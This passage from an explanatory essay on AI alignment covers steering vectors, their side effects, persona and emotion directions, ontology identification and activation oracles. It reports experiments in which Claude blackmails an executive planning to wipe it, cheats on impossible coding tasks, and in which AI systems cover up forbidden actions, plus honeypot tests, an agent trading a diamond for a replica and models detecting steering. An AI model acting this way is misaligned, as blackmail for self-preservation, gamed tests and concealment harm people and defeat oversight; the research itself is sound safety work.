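Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, measured how much success at detecting a concept can differ from success at steering a model with it. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they assembled 72 replies that expressed the concept and 72 that didn't. They used several methods to find directions in two of Google's Gemma-2 models from these replies. Then they tested whether each direction could detect the concept in new text, and whether adding it made the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

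Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

It counts as zero if any rating is zero, so a model that talks about the bridge and ignores the question gets nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
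|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but steered less than half as well. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many learned features, showed the same gap between detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best detected a concept, instead of the one whose existing description matched it, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 while steering fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

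Prompting, which here means putting a request for the concept before the instruction, steered the models best. The models therefore had these concepts and could act on them, but the steering vectors were a poor way to reach them. Prompting also relies on shared concepts, because the model has to connect the words of the request to something it can act on, but it leaves the model to find the right variables. The drawback for an overseer is that other text in the conversation can override the request.

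Wu and colleagues blamed part of the autoencoders' poor results on shallow descriptions, which tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract concepts. A later reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), uses tests that drew on Stack Exchange forums to argue that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

Newer steering methods match prompting on the original score, but fall behind when side effects are included. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without doing more damage overall. Methods with trained directions generally did better than those that took a direction straight from the activations.

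Steering also works much better for some concepts than for others. Earlier work had found that a vector with a good average effect could do nothing on some questions and push the wrong way on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, using the older Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the two activations in each training pair pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along the vector. Both results suggest that steering fails when no single straight line approximates the model's version of the behaviour well. Overseers can check for both patterns before steering, which gives them some early warning that a concept has no simple counterpart in the model.

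### Side effects

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures how common side effects are. The researchers listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, showing initiative and detecting harmful intent, and built a vector for each in three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers steered with each of these at five strengths, and a separate language model scored the replies on all 67 behaviours.

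A typical steering vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. About 64 percent of the variation in the effects followed a single pattern of replies becoming more elaborate or more terse. Many vectors with different labels therefore also affected something like length and detail, although reply length itself explained at most 19 percent of the side effects.

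The similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors explained at most 23 percent of the variation in how steering toward one affected the other. Similarity can't predict these effects much better because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while the effects can have opposite signs. In one of the models, steering toward thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like this.

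The two-number model can show how this happens. Suppose the researchers also build a bluntness vector from examples in which the blunt replies happen to be slightly less honest, so the vector is (−1, 2). Adding the honesty vector (2, 1) raises bluntness by 1, but adding the bluntness vector lowers honesty by 1. The two vectors are at right angles, since $2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = 0$, so researchers relying on a similarity check would expect no interaction.

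Ong and colleagues did better by treating the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. Their forecast of how steering behaviour $i$ will change behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector, $r_j$ is a probe for the other behaviour a few layers later, and $W$ estimates how a change at the steering layer carries through to the probe's layer. They fitted $W$ and the probes on ordinary, unsteered replies. For the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be strongest, it got the direction of change right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the commoner direction. Developers could use such a forecast to decide which behaviours to test, but it only covers behaviours that somebody has thought to list.

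Side effects can also grow when the input changes. Yang and colleagues took vectors built from English examples and applied them to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller Gemma model, the difference-of-means vectors increased expression of their concepts by 0.31 points on the two-point scale, the same gain as in English. But the answers lost 0.61 points of relevance, compared with 0.27 in English. An overseer who checked only whether the concept still appeared would have missed this.

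### Characters as directions

Developers care more about controlling a model's character traits than about controlling how often it mentions a bridge. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors to control such traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The method automatically produces two contrasting groups of activations, and the difference between their means is the persona vector. Developers can use this vector to monitor the trait or subtract it to suppress the trait.

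Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to map whole characters. They instructed three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles, including a lawyer, a ghost and a beehive's collective mind. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions per role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role, subtracted the mean of the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies, and called the result the assistant axis. It lies close to the main axis along which the roles differ, and that main axis ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models.

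Steering changed the models' behaviour roughly as the label suggests. When Lu and colleagues steered away from the assistant end, a model told to act as a debugger introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with ten years of experience, instead of as a language model. Steering further made two of the models write in mystical, theatrical prose, which few people would have predicted from the words "less like an assistant".

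The label is inexact in other ways too. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, the models described themselves more often as therapists and consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. The direction seems to have started as something like "helpful professional". It also differs from harmlessness. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gave harmful answers more often.

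Even an inexact label can support a useful intervention. Lu and colleagues set a floor $\tau$ for how far an activation lies along the axis, and raised only the activations that fell below it:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1. If the floor is 5, the formula moves an activation at 3 up by 2 and leaves an activation at 8 unchanged. The researchers applied this in 8 layers of one model and 16 of another. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that used a role to draw them out, with no loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers had chosen the layers and the floor by comparing results on these tests, so the figure may be a little too favorable.

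### Steering what a model learns

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, in a method called preventative steering. Suppose the new data would teach the model to flatter. If developers add the sycophancy vector during training, the activations already contain the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it. The developers then remove the vector before using the model.

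In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested what else preventative steering changes. They fine-tuned three open models on data that taught hallucination (making up facts) and added the hallucination vector at various strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, 95 percent of the trait remained at the highest strength, yet the model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 61 to 22 percent. In the two Qwen models, compliance fell from 72 to 4 percent and from 91 to 6 percent, while the trait stayed at 70 percent or more. The vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. This may be partly because the hallucination data had damaged refusal and the vector prevented some of that damage.

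The side effect was welcome here, but with sycophancy it depended on the model and the test. After steering, Llama complied with 12 percent of harmful requests on one test, up from 8 percent, but did slightly better on another. Scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed in any of these runs, so developers who tested only for lost ability would have missed these side effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the small changes are uncertain.

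Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction instead of adding one. During training, each activation loses its component along a unwanted direction $u$ of length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used this against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as code with security holes, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. They found the directions with interpretability methods, blocked them during training, and removed the block for testing. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that this reduced misalignment about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. They suggest that the model already contains a misaligned persona, which training can use as a shortcut to writing insecure code. With the shortcut blocked, the model would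 then learn the narrow skill in some other way.

Drake and Eberstadt also found a case where working against the persona increased misalignment. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice and subtracted the persona vector throughout training, misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 percent. Subtracting random vectors of the same size left the rate at or below its starting level. This is the reverse of preventative steering, because training compensated for the subtracted trait by strengthening it. The result shows that pushing a model away from a bad concept during training isn't always safe, even when the concept is the right one. It doesn't show that concept ablation would fail on the same data, because ablation blocks a direction rather than subtracting a fixed vector.

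The label "misaligned persona" also covers more than one direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions that emerged from training on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for the uneven spread of activations, the code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, where 1 would mean the same direction, and no other pair exceeded 0.12. Removing the medical direction from a larger model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent. Removing the code direction did not have this effect. People would say all four models had gone bad, but an overseer who had found the direction in one could not count on using it to block misaligned behavior in the others.

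### Emotions in Claude

Most of these experiments used small open models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was among the most capable models at the time. For each of 171 emotions, they had Claude write short stories about characters who felt it, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main axes of variation in emotionally neutral text. This is a practical version of removing bluntness from the honesty vector. Their claim is about the concepts of emotions, not about whether Claude feels anything.

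In one test, Claude worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to wipe it was having an affair. Claude blackmailed the executive in 72 percent of runs when the researchers added the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, or 5 percent of the average length of an activation, and in none when they added the "calm" vector at the same strength. On programming tasks that have no honest solution, cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent as the researchers increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1. Increasing the strength of the "calm" vector reduced cheating.

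A person who knew only the labels could have predicted these results, which is good evidence that Claude uses something like the human concepts. The evidence is stronger because the vectors came from stories and the tests involved office emails and code. A vector trained directly to produce blackmail would have been much weaker evidence, since it could have done so without corresponding to desperation or any other human concept.

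The labels were less helpful elsewhere. Blackmail increased with the strength of the "angry" vector up to about 0.025, then decreased. At 0.1, Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over the executive. In hindsight, this behavior fits the label "angry", but a developer who had tested only low strengths would have expected still more blackmail. Steering toward calm, which looked like a remedy for blackmail and cheating, also made Claude more sycophantic.

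*Breaking Bad* (2026) found a similar limit with a vector for the sense that a task is going badly. On one task that the model could not complete honestly, adding the vector raised the cheating rate from 41 to 75 percent at a strength of 0.125 and to 87 percent at 0.25. At these strengths, steering seemed to change how long the model kept trying honest fixes, rather than whether it judged the task possible. At higher strengths, steering began to impair the model.

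Successful steering is therefore evidence that the model uses the concept, but only for the strengths, inputs and model that the researchers tested. Sometimes a vector also works in a modified copy of the model it came from. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a copy that training on risky financial advice had made misaligned. Honesty on one test rose from 46 percent to between 75 and 79 percent, above the original model's 56 percent. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 41 percent to between 21 and 24 percent, so restoring honesty did not fully undo the misalignment.

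A model may also react to the steering itself. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that get back on topic partway through an answer after researchers steer them toward an irrelevant one. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can teach models to detect steering and identify the concept, including concepts absent from that training. Detection did not help those models resist. Detection would still matter if overseers used steering to test, for example, how a model behaves when it feels desperate, because a model that recognised the steering could behave differently from one that had become desperate without it.

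### Steering without shared concepts

If a model's concepts were alien, researchers could still steer it. The recipe for making a steering vector would always produce one, just as training always produces a probe, and some vectors would change the model's behaviour. Researchers could also try thousands of directions, or train one, and keep whatever improved the score on their tests. But the name they gave the vector would only describe its effect in those tests, and would give them no reason to expect the same effect in a new situation.

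The invented help-desk model from the first section, which accepts whatever staff say and rejects everything else, shows the difference. Its overseers want it to reject falsehoods, but the vector they build from false and true statements points along $u$, the rarity of the wording, which doesn't affect what the model accepts. They then try other directions on a set of false statements from staff and find that lowering $s$ makes the model reject every one. They name this direction "scepticism". It scores perfectly on that set, but it also makes the model reject true statements from staff.

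## Giving a model goals in human terms

To steer a model, someone has to choose a concept and how strongly to apply it. Developers would also like to give a model a goal, such as keeping the diamond safe, and let it work out which actions serve that goal. The model's concept would then have to match the human one more closely than it does for steering, because a planner searches for whatever scores highest and is likely to find the cases where the two differ.

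### Why a planner can't use human values directly

Suppose people had managed to write down everything they value as a function that scores states of the world. Erik Jenner, one of the three critics of Wentworth's earlier theorems, has argued that a planner still couldn't use it, because the function would have the wrong type. Its inputs are states described in human concepts, while the planner needs a function whose inputs are states described in its own variables:

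$$U_{\text{human}}: \{\text{states in the human ontology}\} \to \mathbb{R} \qquad U_{\text{AI}}: \{\text{states in the AI's ontology}\} \to \mathbb{R}$$

To get from one to the other, developers need a translation $\tau$ that takes each of the AI's states to a human one. Then

$$U_{\text{AI}} = U_{\text{human}} \circ \tau$$

The planner predicts a state, $\tau$ converts it into human terms, and $U_{\text{human}}$ scores the result. The function $\tau$ does much the same thing as $T$ in an honest reporter, except that its output is used to compute a score instead of an answer.

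Developers rarely write down a $\tau$, but training can implicitly determine one. When a reward model learns from people's ratings of videos, as in the SmartVault, it is a function of videos, so nobody has to translate anything explicitly. The implicit $\tau$ is whichever one makes the equation true. Because the raters judge what they see, this $\tau$ maps each video to what a viewer would believe, as the human simulator does.

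To fix this, cognitive scientists could try to model how people's feedback departs from what they really want, and then correct for it. Jenner once thought this was probably impractical but would at least specify the right goal if it worked. He later became much more sceptical, because the corrected preferences would still be about human concepts, and the planner would still need $\tau$.

A reader replied that we can count the translation as part of the error. On this view, people care about the actual diamond but are biased toward approving videos that show one, so a complete model of their biases would include everything $\tau$ has to do. Jenner accepted that this is technically possible. But a researcher who could build that part of the model could use it directly to get honest answers from the AI, and would have little need for the rest of it.

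Another suggestion was to have simulated people solve the problem. A model that imitates humans doesn't need $\tau$, and enough simulated researchers might find $\tau$. Somebody would still have to make sure that the simulation contained people and not some other AI imitating them, which is also a translation problem, though perhaps an easier one.

### The diamond maximizer

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed an early version of the problem, and Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* sets it out in detail. The task is to describe a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define, since its amount is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Choosing it also avoids disputes about what people value.

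The programmers may not know what the universe ultimately consists of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. Even if they know exactly what diamond is, they may still not know where to find it in the agent's model of the world. This second problem arises with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its observations. The programmers know what a program's outputs mean, because those are predictions of what the webcam will record. They don't know what anything else inside the program means, even if it contains a model of every atom. They could tell AIXI to maximise pictures of diamonds, but it would then seize control of the webcam.

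Suppose the programmers restrict the agent to hypotheses they can read. Every hypothesis must describe a universe of classical atoms, in which carbon has the code 6 and each atom comes with a list of its neighbours. The goal is then easy to program, because the agent can count the atoms with code 6 whose lists contain exactly four other atoms with code 6.

Our universe doesn't consist of classical atoms, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the results of quantum experiments is that the agent lives in an atomic universe, where a gigantic computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. According to Arbital, an agent that assigns zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks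 and cares only about carbon that isn't made of them.

A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. The agent could need this step even when its physics hasn't changed. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything new about quarks. Any program that looks for diamonds in one fixed place in the agent's model could then fail.

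Arbital suggests describing the concept by its relations, for instance as something bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and searching the model for a match each time the representation changes. Another idea is to show the agent pictures of diamonds and define a diamond as whatever caused them. Both work only if the agent has a category close to ours. The second also needs a way to exclude broader causes, such as "an object that looks like a diamond", which would explain the same pictures.

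### De Blanc's map between world models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method for translating an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world. Defining the goal over the agent's observations would avoid the need for translation, because these stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejected this option because people care about the world itself, and an agent may manipulate any signal that stands in for it.

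The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from the new model's states to the old one's. The map is stochastic, so it can match a new state half to one old state and half to another. The new goal is $U \circ \phi$, where $U$ is the old goal.

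To choose $\phi$, de Blanc also fits a map $\phi^{-1}$ in the other direction and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it in the new model. The observations should match too. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the maps minimise

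$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four positions and then learns that it has five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle position about half to each of the two old inner positions. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, which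 is what most people would want.

The paper itself calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. An invented example shows a deeper limitation. An agent guards a vault, and its old model has two states: "diamond inside", with value 1, and "outside", with value 0. The camera shows a diamond in the first state and nothing in the second. The agent then adopts a better model with three states, in which the vault holds the genuine diamond, a replica or nothing. The replica looks like a diamond on camera 95 percent of the time.

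The term $D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi)$ measures the error in the translated old model's predictions of what the camera shows. Taken by itself, it is zero when $\phi$ treats the replica as 95 percent "diamond inside" and 5 percent "outside".

| New state | Camera shows a diamond | Value after translation | Value people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine diamond | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Replica | 95% | 0.95 | 0 |
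| Empty vault | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Now the agent can either guard the diamond, which works 90 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the vault empty, or sell it and install a replica, which always works. Guarding is worth 0.90 and the replica is worth 0.95, so the agent sells the diamond. The rest of the criterion makes this slightly worse, because it also favours maps that can take a state into the old model and back again. If the agent's only action is to wait, and waiting changes nothing, minimising the whole expression gives the replica a value of about 0.98.

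De Blanc required that the map depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. But a jeweller and a stage designer could have the same two models and still want different things. The jeweller wants the replica to have no value, while the designer would be happy with it. No rule based only on structure can satisfy both, so some information about what people want has to come from elsewhere. The same is true when deciding whether carbon-14 counts.

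The example also shows how a shared concept can help. If the old model had already contained a state for the replica, with a value of 0, the best map would have matched every state with its counterpart and the agent would have guarded the diamond. People do have the concept of a replica, but the method is least reliable for states that nobody had in mind when they wrote down the goal.

### Having a concept, aiming at it and acting on it

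A goal stated in human terms can fail even when the model has the right concept. The vault's AI might distinguish genuine diamonds from replicas perfectly and still have learned to pursue whatever the raters will call a diamond. Or it might have learned to protect the genuine diamond in every ordinary situation but give up the diamond when someone threatens to shut the AI down.

Shared concepts help most by making it more likely that a model has the concept a goal refers to. They help somewhat with pointing the model at that concept. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that this takes less effort the closer the model's representations are to human abstractions, and that with powerful interpretability tools it could take much less data if the hypothesis is true. But a model that shares more human concepts also has more nearby concepts that developers could target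 by mistake, such as what people believe instead of what is true.

Shared concepts help least with how a model behaves under pressure, because a model can understand a concept without acting on it, just as an embezzler usually knows what theft is. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates following instructions on safe inputs from behaving well on "dangerous inputs", where the AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers can observe good behaviour on safe inputs fairly easily. They can't simply try out dangerous inputs, so they have to infer how the AI would behave on them from cases where less is at stake.

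### Retargeting the search

Wentworth's proposal, which he calls retargeting the search, depends more heavily than the others on the model already having the right concept. It assumes that a capable model contains a general-purpose search, a process that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Researchers with very good interpretability tools would find this search and the model's internal concept for what they want the model to pursue, then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

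If this method worked, developers would set the model's goal themselves, so they wouldn't have to worry that training had instilled a different one. They would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth expected that the model would seldom have a single concept matching the target, so developers would have to compose it from several, as one writes a sentence in a foreign language. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". He also thought the method too fragile for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could then be disastrous.

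*The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that even if a weak version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a model's concepts for the things we care about could be too fuzzy to use as goals. The fuzziness would matter little for describing ordinary cases, but a search for the best example of a concept would tend toward edge cases, where an odd arrangement might count as an excellent example of human flourishing.

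Much of the dispute has been about whether models contain a search to retarget. One critic thought it unlikely, because search takes more computation than rules of thumb. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in how it came up with those plans, which retargeting wouldn't change. Another critic pointed to Stockfish, a chess program whose search relies on knowledge of which positions tend to win. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, that knowledge would be of little use and its tables of solved endgames would be worthless.

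Wentworth replied that a good search can produce its own rules of thumb. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide, and the same method works for any other destination. He also cited a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and moderated online debates, apparently by directing the same general ability at each task. This is a fair answer to the Stockfish example, but it doesn't show whether the ability sits in one place where a researcher could retarget it. The critic who doubted the search also expected retargeting an adult human to fail, even with full access to the brain.

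The same critic pointed out that some other schemes can still benefit from poor interpretability tools, which matters if humans and AI models share only some concepts. If two AIs debate in front of a human judge, one might show that the other is thinking about making pathogens, which would be useful even if nobody could read the rest of its thoughts. Such a partial reading wouldn't help with retargeting, which needs the whole target.

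### Training on principles stated in words

Developers today use a much less precise method. They describe in ordinary language how the model should behave and why, and train it on text that reflects this description. They don't locate the relevant concepts inside the model, so training has to connect the words to those concepts.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied how well this works. They used honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In these situations, a model acting on its own with a strong goal finds that it could advance the goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

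The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant had resisted the temptation, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant's actions were as acceptable as before, but it now usually discussed its ethical reasons for them.

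| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and giving ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The data in the last row are the most informative, because they contain nothing like the test. In each conversation, a user has a reasonable aim and could achieve it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools and is not tempted to do either itself. Claude drafted each scenario from one part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. It then answered the user and rewrote the answer with that part of the constitution in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewrite,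 the rate of misaligned actions was 19 percent, so the advice format alone did not produce the improvement.

One explanation is that the examples of resisting temptation fit two lessons equally well. A model could learn to act ethically, or it could learn to resist temptation in stories of this type. Advice to a user on a copyright dispute fits only the first lesson. The other results are consistent with this. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

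In another experiment, the researchers trained a model that was not yet an assistant on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models with better recall of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests that they hadn't merely memorised it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related result, in which alignment training generalised better after a model had been taught its written specification.

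These experiments measured behaviour, so they show only indirectly which concepts the models used. A model would make the same choice in every honeypot whether it relied on "ethical" or "what Anthropic would approve of", because blackmail is obviously wrong. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that they learned a concept of Claude's values without fully connecting it to their own conduct.

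Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting badly designed rewards. Later experience at Anthropic was even less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Claude presumably had the concepts needed to recognise these acts as wrong, so it is more likely that training failed to aim it at those concepts, or that it failed to act on them under pressure.

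Other work has found fixes that generalise well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks can already measure, and they contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. So for a concept like deception, training can generalise across many situations where people can tell whether the model deceived anyone, but there is no comparable evidence for situations where they can't.

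### Is translation the right way to think about the problem?

Some researchers find this framing unhelpful. One critic compared ontology identification to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do, and to the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. Every working program gets around the first and every useful learning method gets around the second, but engineers gain almost nothing by thinking about them. Perhaps a successful alignment method will also solve ontology identification without anyone having considered it.

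Jenner agreed that training a reporter in the obvious way might simply produce the honest one, but he thought this too risky to rely on without better arguments. He contrasted it with the no-free-lunch theorems, which don't worry researchers because they have repeatedly seen learning methods generalise well in a world with a great deal of regular structure. Researchers had no such record for translation between ontologies. He also conceded that the framing isn't obviously the best one for any single problem, but he thought it useful for showing that problems which look different have a common core, and for exposing proposals that rest on the unstated assumption that the translation has been done.

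A commenter on the Arbital article complained more specifically that the difficulty comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent's model by hand, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real values. An agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could keep using the same learning process when its model of physics changed. The commenter still thought that getting agents to care about the world, and not just their perceptions of it, was a real problem, but found the diamond example a strange way to approach it.

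The complaint has largely proved right, since language models learn what "diamond" means from text without anyone specifying its atoms. But Jenner's reason for concern remains. The experience of good generalisation that he found missing now exists for concepts such as blackmail, where people can recognise a failure when they see one, and the idea of a translation adds little for these. It is more useful in a case like the replica, where the model's predictions may be perfect and the raters satisfied even though the score is based on the wrong thing.

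Another response is to choose a goal that needs less translating, such as corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and helps them do so. Jenner guessed that something like the translation problem would affect corrigibility too, but said he had thought about it less. A reader expected the problem to matter far less for corrigibility, reasoning that a roughly corrigible AI would see what to do in most cases without knowing everything people value.

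Fewer concepts would need translating, but some still would, such as "the people in charge", "shut down" and "mislead". Arbital gives the example of an agent that should consult its programmers when in doubt. The agent has learned that programmers are made of carbon atoms, but it can now find only quantum fields. Arbital adds that programmers may be easier to identify than most things, because they are the cause of the agent's code.

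Arbital also recommends asking, rather than acting on a weighted mixture, when a goal could mean several things. In the vault, the agent would treat the replica's 0.95 as a sign that "diamond inside" is ambiguous, and would ask the owner before selling anything. It could do this without knowing whether the owner was a jeweller or a stage designer. It would need to notice that the new model had split an old state in two, and to describe the difference in words the owner understands.

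## Translating internal states into text

An agent that asks its owner about the replica has to put the difference into words itself. Overseers may not want to rely on the agent's own description, so researchers have trained verbalizers, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. An overseer using a probe or a steering vector chooses the concept beforehand, whereas a verbalizer can describe concepts that nobody thought to look for, as long as it has words for them.

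### Answering questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains the number of a layer, a row of question marks that act as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's own processing, the researchers add one activation from the model under study at each placeholder:

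$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and $v$ is the activation under study, which the formula rescales to the same length as $h$. This is the same operation as adding a steering vector, except that the oracle then has to report on $v$.

Each oracle learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone to take. Others were yes-or-no questions made from labelled datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In most examples, the oracle had to produce the few words just before or after the activations, so any text could supply the answers.

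In all these examples, either people know the answer or the surrounding text contains it. An activation oracle is therefore in much the same position as the SmartVault's reporter, and its training could produce a human simulator as easily as a direct translator.

The oracles also worked in some unfamiliar cases. Karvonen and colleagues trained them only on activations from the original models, then tested them on copies that had been fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some of these copies hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads activations. The researchers also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name. Oracles for the open models got about 14 percent of the facts right, up from 5 percent without oracle training, and one for Claude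 Haiku 3.5 got 35 percent.

Most of those answers were still wrong, and the oracle gave no warning. Its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when its confidence is low.

### From activation to English and back

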